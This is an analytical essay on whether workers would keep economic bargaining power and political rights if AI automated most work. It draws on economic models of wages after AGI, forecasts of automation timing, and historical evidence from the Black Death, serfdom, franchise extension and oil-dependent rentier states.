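In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out how an economy could get from the top row of the table to the bottom one. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with computers. Even then, using them may cost more than it's worth. Replacing a person in each kind of work takes a certain amount of computing power, and the supply of computing power is limited at any moment, though it keeps growing. Restrepo teaches at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic.

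Restrepo calls work essential, or a "bottleneck", if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods, doing science and keeping order. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and even judging court cases as examples, but says the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

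In the model, computers eventually take on all the essential work. If people kept one essential task, such as delivering food, while computers did the rest, the computers' output would grow every year but deliveries would not. An extra delivery would therefore become increasingly valuable, until it was worth using computers for deliveries too.

This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, because the principle doesn't require both to specialise completely. A very large country may produce everything and set the prices at which a small one trades, and Restrepo's AI economy is in the large country's position.

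Once computers do all the essential work, and leaving aside any supplementary work that only people do, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

People and machines used to multiply each other's output, but if AI does nearly all the work, each adds to the total separately. A worker then earns an amount equal to the output of the computing power needed to replace them.

Suppose that each unit of computing power produces one unit of output, and that replacing any one of 100 workers takes 50 units of computing power. Each worker then earns 50, and together they add 5,000 to output. If the computers also produce 5,000, the labour share is 50% and a total stoppage would halve output. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, each worker still earns 50, but the labour share and the share of output lost in a total stoppage both fall to about 1%.

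In the earlier wage formula, pay could not exceed *c*, the cost of an AI that does the same job. In Restrepo's economy, competition between employers also pushes pay up to *c*, since any of them would hire a person for less. The worker can therefore earn *c* elsewhere, which leaves no surplus to bargain over. If staff walk out, their employer can buy the same work from a data centre at the same price.

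People who do supplementary work that computers haven't taken over earn less than *c*, because employers would automate their work if they earned more. Better algorithms don't necessarily lower anyone's pay. If every kind of work took half as much computing power, each unit of computing power would also produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. A worker's pay falls only if the computing power needed to automate their work falls faster than it does for work in general.

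Restrepo's figures also give a rough idea of how long this would take. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at 10^21, based on an estimate for early 2023. Eight billion brains could therefore do at least 8,000 times as much as all computers in 2023. For the labour share to fall to 1%, computers would need about 100 times the capacity of all those brains, which is 20 to 30 doublings from the 2023 level. At one doubling a year, that would take until the 2040s or 2050s, and at two a year until the 2030s. These dates could be badly wrong, because brain capacity is a crude guide to the computing power needed to replace a worker. But inventing AGI would not end workers' leverage immediately, because someone would still have to build enough computers to run it.

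### Whether wages hold up

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If markets are competitive, moving people there can't raise total output, so they must already be earning at least as much outside the zone as they would produce in it.

The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it, though Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of such resources. Total wages do not fall in the model, but people whose rare skills earned a premium lose it once AI can do their work.

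Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, are less optimistic about wages. In their model, the economy needs every task, and machines take over the simplest ones first. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula, automation raises wages by increasing productivity and lowers them by leaving people fewer tasks. Investment in machines also raises wages, because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. So wages tend to rise at first, then fall if automation outpaces investment.

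At the start of the model, machines do 61% of tasks and workers get 66% of income. If the stock of machines never grew, output would be 31% higher by the time machines could do 82% of tasks, but wages would be 64% lower. Beyond that point, the tasks that only people can do no longer employ everyone. Some workers have to do work that machines can also do, so every worker is paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

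Even then, a total strike would halt the economy, because it still needs the 18% of tasks that only people can do. Workers as a whole can therefore keep this power even if their pay collapses. But a total strike would be hard to organise. If only those in the essential jobs went on strike, employers could replace them with some of the many workers who were competing with machines for low pay.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The last column of the table follows from their formula for output.

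| Scenario | Automation | Wages | Cost of a total stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year | All output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete | All output until automation is complete, then a shrinking part |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | The same, but sooner |
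| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 | All output |

In these simulations, the economy grows by 18% a year in the long run after full automation. If all workers stopped working at the point of full automation, output would fall by 18%, given the model's starting stock of machines. After the number of machines had grown by 18% a year for 20 years, the same stoppage would reduce output by less than 1%.

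The two models are more compatible than they seem. When wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, they fall to what people would earn without machines. Restrepo's guarantee also compares wages with those in an economy where computers do no work. Today's workers earn much more than they would without machines, so their wages could fall a lot without contradicting either model.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, then even in the business-as-usual scenario wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. If AI also speeds up research, wages can grow faster and faster. Korinek and Suh don't combine the two extensions, though they expect fixed resources to limit growth eventually.

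Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Workers can earn more from a smaller share if output grows enough. They estimate that in each of 12 rich countries, including the United States, the labour share is above the level that would maximise wages. They attribute about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share.

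The logic is sound, but the estimates are less reliable. They assume competitive markets, and Autor and Kausik say that if the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages should fall too. Their formula also uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would change the sign of the main term for the United States, so the result seems to depend partly on the choice of unit. The data also come from economies where labour was essential. A rise in wages as the labour share falls from 68% to 58% is weak evidence about what happens when it falls to 1%, and no evidence about whether workers could still stop production.

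### Reasons people may stay needed

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists eight reasons why people might still have work after AGI. Korinek regards four as temporary, including the time it takes to install machines and to teach them skills that nobody has written down. These delays protect most workers for a while and last longest where competition is weak, as in government offices. The other four may last longer because they depend on what people value. Some of these reasons protect workers' incomes much better than their bargaining power.

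Slow progress in robotics would protect many workers and their leverage. Lorry drivers, nurses and electricians could still cause serious disruption by striking, even if AI did all office work. In 2024, Korinek thought robots able to do any human job were probably more than five years away, though AGI could help design them. In a podcast summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. In the meantime, former office workers would compete for physical jobs. They could quickly replace striking warehouse staff, but would need years to qualify as electricians.

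Laws that reserve jobs for humans protect far fewer people. Politicians, judges and company officers must be human, and many medical and legal services need a qualified professional. Korinek expects some professionals to become a "human veneer" who mostly pass on an AI system's advice. They could still have a lot of leverage. If only a doctor may approve a treatment, doctors can shut down a hospital by refusing to sign. But a long strike would give lawmakers a reason to change the rule.

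Reserving enough jobs for people could protect most workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can then keep growing even when machines could do everything. They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A country that did this would probably face strong pressure to stop, especially if its rivals didn't do the same.

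Customers may prefer people as therapists, childminders, footballers or priests. This could employ many workers, since rich customers may want a lot of human attention. Restrepo doubts the preference would survive if AI's work were sufficiently better, asking whether parents would deny a sick child better care because it lacked a human touch. Even if it did, few of these workers would have much leverage. People would miss live football, but the economy could carry on without it, and a childminders' strike would do less damage if parents no longer had jobs.

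Workers would have the most leverage if there were still essential tasks that AI couldn't do. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if AI can do some essential tasks but not others, all workers move to the ones it can't do, where they are scarce and well paid. That would protect most people, but only if they can learn the work. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, machines overtake the less skilled first. A shrinking group may then earn more and more, while everyone else earns what it would cost to use a machine instead.

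The few workers still needed could stop the economy, but they might use that power mainly to benefit themselves, as Samsung's memory workers did when they won far larger bonuses than their colleagues in consumer electronics. Employers would also have more reason to automate these workers' jobs than any others. In Restrepo's model, workers lose their wage premium when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

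Korinek also expects people to keep deciding whether AI systems behave as society wants, since only people can say what that is. This work needs few people, and they have leverage only if the owners of AI can't go ahead without their approval.

### When forecasters expect full automation

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

| Forecasters | Event | Central forecast | Spread or change |
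|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Patel | Superintelligence | 2027 | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% chance of the same before 2029 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | 2047 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
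| Large survey of experts | AI better than people at every task | 2047 | 13 years earlier than in the previous survey |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 | Previously 2164 |

The spring 2026 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The dates assume the event happens before 2100. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts give the event a 50% chance of happening by the late 2050s.

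The later dates probably deserve less weight. The same experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the large survey's forecasts also changed a lot in one year. It puts the central estimates of prediction markets, and of models based on computing trends, in the 2030s.

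Evidence from ordinary work suggests that AI is improving steadily across many jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. For tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, though only to a minimally acceptable standard.

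Many economists expect people to keep working even if AI advances very quickly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The median economist predicted that 55% of American adults would still be in the labour force in 2050, down from about 62% now, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026) gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. Economists put the chance of such rapid progress at 14%.

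Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects jobs to change radically, but argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). However, high employment wouldn't show that workers had kept their bargaining power. In Restrepo's model, everyone can have a job at decent pay even if the economy could do without their work.

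The gap between 2047 and 2116 in the large survey arises partly because full automation requires both AI that can do the work and businesses that adopt it. The threat of automation can lower pay as soon as an employer could plausibly carry it out, but an employer can keep producing during a strike only if the machines are already running. Workers may therefore lose pay years before they lose the power to stop production.

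## Labour scarcity, revolt and the vote in history

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have rights partly because others need their work. If so, rights should improve when labour becomes scarce and weaken when machines replace it. European history allows a rough test of both predictions. The Black Death made labour scarce within a few years, and threshing machines took winter work away from English farm labourers shortly before Parliament widened the right to vote.

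### The Black Death and serfdom

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed around 40% of the population. Wages later rose in much of western Europe, but not immediately or everywhere, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* by Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022). In England, prices jumped while the law held pay down, so real wages fell by about 20% in the first two years. They then rose strongly until 1400. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350. Spain already had few people for its land, and the plague wrecked its trade and farming, so wages fell for the rest of the century.

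Landowners tried to stop workers from using their new bargaining power. England capped wages by law from 1349, and Florence fined people who left their farms to look for better work. The English caps held for about a decade, then failed more and more often, because a landlord did better by paying extra than by leaving a field unharvested. Landlords as a group gained from low wages, but each gained by paying more, just as a striker can gain by going back to work while the others stay out.

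Around 1300, about half of England's people were serfs, legally bound to a lord and owing him labour or fees. The share fell to 35% by 1400, and by 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. Jedwab and colleagues cite a study of 28 English manors that found serfdom declined mainly because people moved away, and much less because they rebelled or their lords freed them.

Labour was scarce in both western and eastern Europe. Workers in the west later became freer, but lords in the east imposed serfdom or tightened it after 1500, and it lasted into the 19th century.

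### Why scarcity can lead to freedom or bondage

The economist Evsey Domar explained the eastern outcome in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). If land is free and anyone can start a farm, a landowner must pay workers at least what they could earn on their own farms, which leaves the landowner nothing. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together. If a government wants a class of landowners who live off other people's labour, it has to take away the peasants' right to leave.

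Russia fits this account well. From the late 15th century Moscow was constantly at war and couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land with peasants to work it. But peasants were moving to newly conquered territory in the east and south, and great lords were luring others away with better terms. The soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from leaving, and Russian peasants, who were still free in 1550, had become serfs by 1650.

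Domar admits that the theory is of little use for England after the Black Death, where labour also became scarce but serfdom did not return. The theory shows why landowners wanted serfs but can't predict whether they would get them.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) adds the worker's outside option, meaning what the worker could get by leaving. In the model, an employer can spend money on guards, friendly courts or anything else that makes refusing or running away worse for the worker. The employer pays the worker when the work succeeds. Working harder makes success more likely, so an employer who demands more effort pays more often and saves more by using threats to keep each payment low. A worker with a good alternative is expensive to motivate, so the employer asks for less effort and has less to gain from threats.

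Scarce labour has two opposite effects on coercion in this model. Fewer workers produce less, so the price of what they produce goes up, and forcing someone to work becomes more profitable. But other employers want workers too, so workers have better alternatives. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger than the second. The numbers below are invented to show how the same plague could have had different results.

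| | Value of what a worker produces | What the worker could get elsewhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| After it, with strong towns nearby | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| After it, with weak towns and high grain prices | 140 | 70 | 70 |

In the second row the lord has less reason to pay for coercion than before, and in the third row he has much more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the second row. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns for workers to flee to, and western buyers wanted its grain.

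The model also implies that coerced workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer has more reason to buy guns to coerce them with. Free workers usually gain from a more productive employer, because there is more to share.

Estonia provides some of the best evidence, because written contracts between lords and serfs set out how many days the serfs had to work on the lord's fields. The plague of 1710–12 killed an estimated 57% of Estonians. Death rates differed widely between neighbouring estates, and Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, finds nothing about the estates that explains the differences. Twenty years later, serfs owed an average of 27.5 days of labour a week for about six hectares of land, which two to four households typically shared. They owed about 2 more days a week on estates where the loss of population was one standard deviation larger. The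 figure rises to about 5 days when Raster uses recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the plague, though that estimate is very imprecise.

Estonian serfs had few places to go because German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. When the law allowed former serfs to move, those who moved went to estates that demanded 2.3 fewer days of labour on average for the same amount of land. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* also finds more coercion where workers were scarcer, across 11,349 Bohemian villages in 1757.

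The need for people's work has protected those who could leave, but it has also given others a reason to coerce those who couldn't. AI could therefore remove a motive for coercion. Domar expected slavery to end in a crowded, poor society, because once wages fall to subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave. He wrote that the slaves "become free provided they stay poor." If AI made human work nearly worthless, owners would have little reason to force anyone to work. People would be free in the same sense, but they would have little bargaining power because few would need their work.

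### Protection for people who were hard to replace

The persecution of Jews during the plague is also a more direct test of whether being needed protects a group with little power. Many Christians blamed Jews for the disease. At least 363 European towns had a Jewish community, and about half of these towns killed or expelled their Jewish residents.

Among the 124 towns for which Jedwab and colleagues have data on both plague deaths and persecution, those that lost more of their people were less likely to attack their Jewish residents. They suggest that this was because many Jews were merchants, doctors or lenders, whose skills a devastated town badly needed. This protective effect was 50% larger where Jews lent money and vanished where other moneylenders worked nearby.

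Towns with very high mortality might have had fewer people left to organise a massacre, but that wouldn't explain why moneylending mattered. Being useful protected Jews less near places where people had earlier accused them of ritual murder, and in towns that the plague first reached around Christmas or Easter. People's usefulness apparently made violence against them less likely, but only while nobody else could do the same work, and it protected them less where hatred was strong.

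### Why elites share the vote

Workers who could neither strike nor leave could sometimes revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did The West Extend The Franchise?* that this threat led European elites to give poorer people the vote in the 19th century. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited their work on how institutions change when it awarded them and Simon Johnson the Nobel prize in economics.

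Suppose a country produces 100 a year. A small elite decides on taxes and keeps 80, and the poor get 20. In most years the poor can't organise a revolt, but this year a bad harvest and a lost war have made one possible. A revolt would permanently destroy 60 of the 100 and give the poor the remaining 40 each year. One round of the game then goes as follows, if the poor look ten years ahead:

1. The elite offers money. The most it can do is raise the poor's income to 60 this year.
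2. The poor consider what will happen afterwards. The elite will pay again only when they can revolt again, which they expect in one year out of five. In the other years they will be back to 20, so their average income in later years will be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28.
3. Accepting the money is therefore worth 60 + 9 × 28 = 312 over ten years, while a revolt is worth 400. The poor turn the money down.
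4. The elite offers the vote. As a majority, the poor can now set taxes every year, and they take 50. That is worth 500, so they accept. The elite keeps 50 a year instead of losing everything.

The elite would have preferred to promise the poor 45 a year, which would also leave the poor better off than a revolt. But nothing would stop the elite from cutting the payment back to 20 in a quiet year. The vote solves this commitment problem by changing who sets the payment in quiet years.

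| Outcome | Poor's income this year | Average in later years | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Money, if revolt is possible one year in five | 60 | 28 | 312 |
| Money, if revolt is possible four years in five | 60 | 52 | 528 |
| The vote | 50 | 50 | 500 |

If the poor can revolt in most years, as in the third row, they can trust the elite to keep paying them, so the elite doesn't need to share power. Germany's chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when workers' organisations were growing fast, but did not let workers' representatives choose the government. When the threat of revolt is rare, the poor can't rely on continued payments, and the elite has to give them the vote.

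If AI is going to make revolt harder, the model suggests that people should ask for lasting rights while they can still threaten revolt, rather than settle for payments. But the vote might not last. Once revolt is impossible, the elite in the example could gain 30 a year by cancelling elections. It will keep elections only if cancelling them would cost more than that, for instance because officials, soldiers or workers would refuse to cooperate. Similarly, an elite that can put down any revolt for less than 30 a year has no reason to offer the vote in the first place.

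It is hard to measure how often revolts become possible, and for how long. Ova (2026), an independent researcher, estimates in *Crisis without Collapse* that the opportunity ends roughly four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, because by then people have got used to being poorer. The estimate comes from research on how quickly happiness recovers after bad events, not from data on revolts. Ova also argues that personalised news feeds make revolts less likely, because people who each read a different feed can't see how many others are angry, as they could if they gathered in a square.

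AI might also make revolt more likely for a time. Turchin, who looks for patterns in past revolutions, argues that discontented masses achieve little without educated leaders who have turned against the government, and that AI could create many such leaders by taking graduates' jobs. He worries most about lawyers, noting that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. But lawyers are common in politics of every kind, so it's easy to find them among revolutionaries. The number of lawyers per 1,000 Americans also rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010 without a revolution. Turchin's argument gives better grounds for thinking that graduates would be effective rebels than for predicting that they will rebel.

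### Threshing machines and the Reform Act

Threshing, which separates grain from the stalks, was the main winter work in the English countryside until the end of the 18th century. Horse- or water-powered machines could then do in weeks work that had taken labourers months. Between the summers of 1830 and 1832, labourers took part in about 3,000 riots, according to a research brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). They smashed threshing machines, burned farm buildings and sent landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

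*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found more riots where farmers used the machines. That alone doesn't show that the machines caused the riots, since farmers might have bought them where relations with labourers were already bad. Caprettini and Voth therefore predict where farmers adopted the machines from each parish's share of heavy soil, which local quarrels couldn't have affected. The machines still appear to be an important cause of unrest. The main weakness of this method is that heavy soil could have affected labourers' lives in other ways.

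The machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work, and to more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made them poor. Labourers with a decent outside option apparently took it rather than riot. If AI worsens many people's outside options at once, it could weaken them in wage negotiations and also make them more dangerous to the government.

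The riots also helped to change Parliament. In a 2015 study of the Reform Act of 1832, Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. The riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and constituencies with more of them nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Only about 344,000 people could vote, so better-off voters were responding to violence they had seen for themselves. Local poverty could have caused both the riots and the support for reform, but the timing fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory. The theory also fits Aidt and Peter Jensen's (2014) finding that European countries were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in neighbouring countries.

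These labourers had political influence just as machines were making them less necessary. They couldn't have won much by refusing to thresh, but a few people could still burn a barn. So workers who lose economic leverage don't immediately lose the ability to threaten force.

The labourers themselves gained little. Courts sentenced about 250 rioters to death. The authorities commuted most of these sentences, but they hanged 19 rioters and sent hundreds to Australia. The Reform Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers didn't get it until 1884. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. One interpretation is that the elite bought off the group most able to lead a revolution and left the rest without allies. That would still be a response to the threat of revolt, but it differs from the simple model, in which the people who threaten revolt get the vote.

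### Other reasons to share the vote

Elites may also have extended the vote because they expected to gain from it. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that a larger electorate gives politicians a reason to provide public services instead of favours.

Suppose a town has ten voters and a budget of 100. The council can spend it on sewers, which are worth 12 to each voter, or on favours such as jobs and contracts. A politician who promises favours to six voters can offer each of them almost 17, so they prefer the favours, and he wins. But the ten voters get only 10 each on average, less than the sewers are worth. If the town has 100 voters and the same budget, a politician needs 51 of them and can offer each only about 2. A politician who promises sewers now wins, and the original ten voters each get a benefit worth 12 instead of an average of 10.

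This explanation fits Britain's growing cities, where the rich also caught cholera. It doesn't depend on a threat of revolt or on the new voters being useful as workers. The elite keeps the larger electorate because it wants the services. If AI made clean water, security and healthcare cheap to provide, and the rich could buy them privately, they would have less reason to share power under this explanation too.

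Competition between parties also helped extend the vote. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives passed a wider extension than the Liberals had proposed a year earlier, partly to outdo them. Wars that required mass armies gave governments another reason to reward ordinary men with the vote. The history of women's suffrage is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that people get rights because others need their work. Economies had always depended on women's work, paid and unpaid, yet Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, when Swiss men approved the change in a referendum even though there was no danger of revolution.

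The threat of revolt also poorly explains the differences between today's democracies. Ova compares income inequality before and after taxes and benefits in 2019, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it.

| Country | Before taxes and benefits | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.505 | 0.395 |
| United Kingdom | 0.508 | 0.366 |
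| Finland | 0.512 | 0.273 |

In Ova's theory, elites redistribute just enough to prevent a revolt. But Finland redistributes far more than the United States and doesn't seem any closer to revolution. Strong unions, party systems and voters' expectations are more likely explanations for the difference. This suggests that once people have the vote, they can use it to gain more than they got in the bargain that first produced it.

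### Pensioners

Retired people can't strike, and few could contribute much to a revolt, yet in many democracies they have protected their incomes better than younger people. In 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from about ten million pensioners. After a year of public anger and bad election results, it gave the payment back to most of them.

Votes help explain why governments pay pensions. If 25 of every 100 voters are pensioners and a party wins them all, it needs only 26 of the other 75 for a majority. But votes give pensioners power only over people who need those votes. From 2010, Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions, although pensioners voted, because foreign lenders made cuts a condition of the loans that kept the state running. Governments can also pay pensions without competitive elections, as China does, though its retired city employees get many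 times more than its retired farmers.

Family ties give workers a reason to support pensions. Suppose two workers each pay 10 in tax to fund a pension of 20. Abolishing the pension would cut each worker's tax by 10, but they would save nothing overall if their parents then needed the same 20 from them. Anyone whose parents lived to 100 would pay much more. Children are in a similar position, since they can't vote but have parents who can.

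Workers also expect to grow old, and each generation pays for the pensions of the one before because it expects the next to do the same. This expectation makes the promise of a pension more credible than the elite's promise in the franchise game. The arrangement depends on a working majority that will want pensions later and can defend them now. Most of the people who went on strike in France in 2023 against a higher pension age were still working.

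Votes probably matter most in ordinary politics, since a British government can lose an election over heating payments without anyone going on strike. But we can't tell from history how well votes would protect pensioners in a country where most adults didn't work, because no large democracy has been in that position. The closest cases are states that live off oil revenue, and few of those are democracies.

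If AI did nearly all the work, most adults would be like pensioners, living on payments from the owners of AI instead of wages. Pensioners today may have relatives who pay taxes or work in the police, and they can count on support from millions of workers who want a pension themselves. People living on AI payments would still have votes and families, but nobody in those families could strike. Their main advantage would be that they were cheap to support. If the economy produced 1,000 and the payments came to 50, the owners could gain at most 5% of output by ending the payments, so even a modest risk of unrest might be enough to make them continue.

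## States that no longer depend on taxing workers

A government that taxes people's pay has a financial reason to keep them healthy, educated and employed. On average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income tax and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue, and taxes on goods and services nearly a third. Taxes on company profits brought in only 11.5% in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The American federal government relies even more on people's incomes, getting more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes and about a tenth from corporate tax. Most of the income tax falls on pay, though part of it falls on dividends and capital gains.

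If AI did nearly all the work, governments would lose most of the revenue they get from taxing workers and would have to tax AI companies or their owners instead. They would then resemble rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or other resources rather than from taxing workers. Many rentier states neglect their people, though some are generous.

### The intelligence curse

The argument of Drago and Laine's essays runs as follows:

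1. Governments and large companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who holds power, through votes or the threat of revolt.
2. AGI will bring in the money without people's work.
3. AI will also help those in power to detect and stop threats to their position.
4. Governments and companies will therefore have little reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare, and people without money will find it hard to demand them.

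Suppose schooling a child costs the government 10 and raises the child's lifetime earnings by 40. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back 12, a gain of 2. If AI cuts the increase in earnings to 20, the government gets back only 6 and loses 4 on every pupil. The schooling may still be worth much more to the child than it costs, but the government now needs some other reason to provide it, such as winning parents' votes.

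Losing the tax revenue from workers isn't enough to make a government stop investing in them. A government that earns nothing from schools will still build them if it would otherwise lose an election. Drago and Laine accept this, and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the "intelligence curse". Their first premise also leaves out motives other than money and power. Many governments pay for the care of people with severe disabilities, who will never pay much tax and have few votes, although their relatives' votes may also be a reason.

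The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a similar argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He expects that if elites no longer needed a productive population, they would gain from undoing reforms such as public education and would have no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

### Neglect that nobody intends

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone in power wants to neglect citizens. In their account, states provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They think this need helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

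Governments have several reasons to hand work to AI. Rival countries may do it first, and AI officials would be cheaper, work around the clock, and wouldn't take bribes or build up power of their own. Each replacement can make sense by itself, but together they leave the state with less need for its citizens as taxpayers or staff.

In a hypothetical country, the government gets 60% of its revenue from AI companies and 5% from taxes on wages. A town and a data centre need the same supply of electricity. The finance ministry calculates that the data centre will bring in more tax, and it reaches the same answer in most later cases, although nobody there has decided that towns don't matter. The AI companies can spend some of their growing profits on lobbying for easier rules, which makes them richer still.

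People would still vote, but ministers might rely on AI systems to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones. Citizens would find laws made this way hard to follow or challenge, and parliaments might need other AI systems to check the work.

The two accounts differ in who ends up in control. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a small group of people keeps most of the benefits. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians could lose control along with everyone else, in which case electing better ones would not be enough. No country has automated its government to anything like this extent, so both accounts rely on the example of rentier states.

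### Does oil make countries less democratic?

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), which helped start the statistical research on this question, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. It found that countries with larger oil exports relative to their economies were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and each country's earlier form of government. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points.

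Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory of the rentier state, since farming employs many people and the proceeds mostly go to private sellers. Oil also did more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points within five years if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000.

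Ross considers several explanations for why oil might hinder democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people demand less of their government. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. And oil can make a country richer without creating the educated workforce that tends to push for democracy. The idea about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where kings who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation. Ross also cites a sceptic of this idea, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

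Countries with oil may differ from others in ways that these comparisons miss. Researchers can address this by looking only at how each country changes over time, but Ross notes that the effect of oil is then no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) extended this approach with data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic. The remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.

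Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that a country's past is a poor guide to what it would have been like without oil. Suppose an oil producer's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while similar countries without oil go from 20 to 60. The oil producer has become more democratic, but its score might have been 30 points higher without oil.

Andersen and Ross also argue that oil's effect changed in the 1970s. Until then, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the oilfields or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

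From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross count only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers. When they let the effect of oil change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's statistical model, they find that oil holds back democracy in the later period.

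The effect is fairly small. An extra $2,600 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 to 5 points out of 100 over five years, depending on which year Andersen and Ross choose as the turning point. They acknowledge that they can't prove the takeover of the oilfields caused the change. Still, their explanation of why the two sets of results differ is convincing. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a separate review of the research, finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive.

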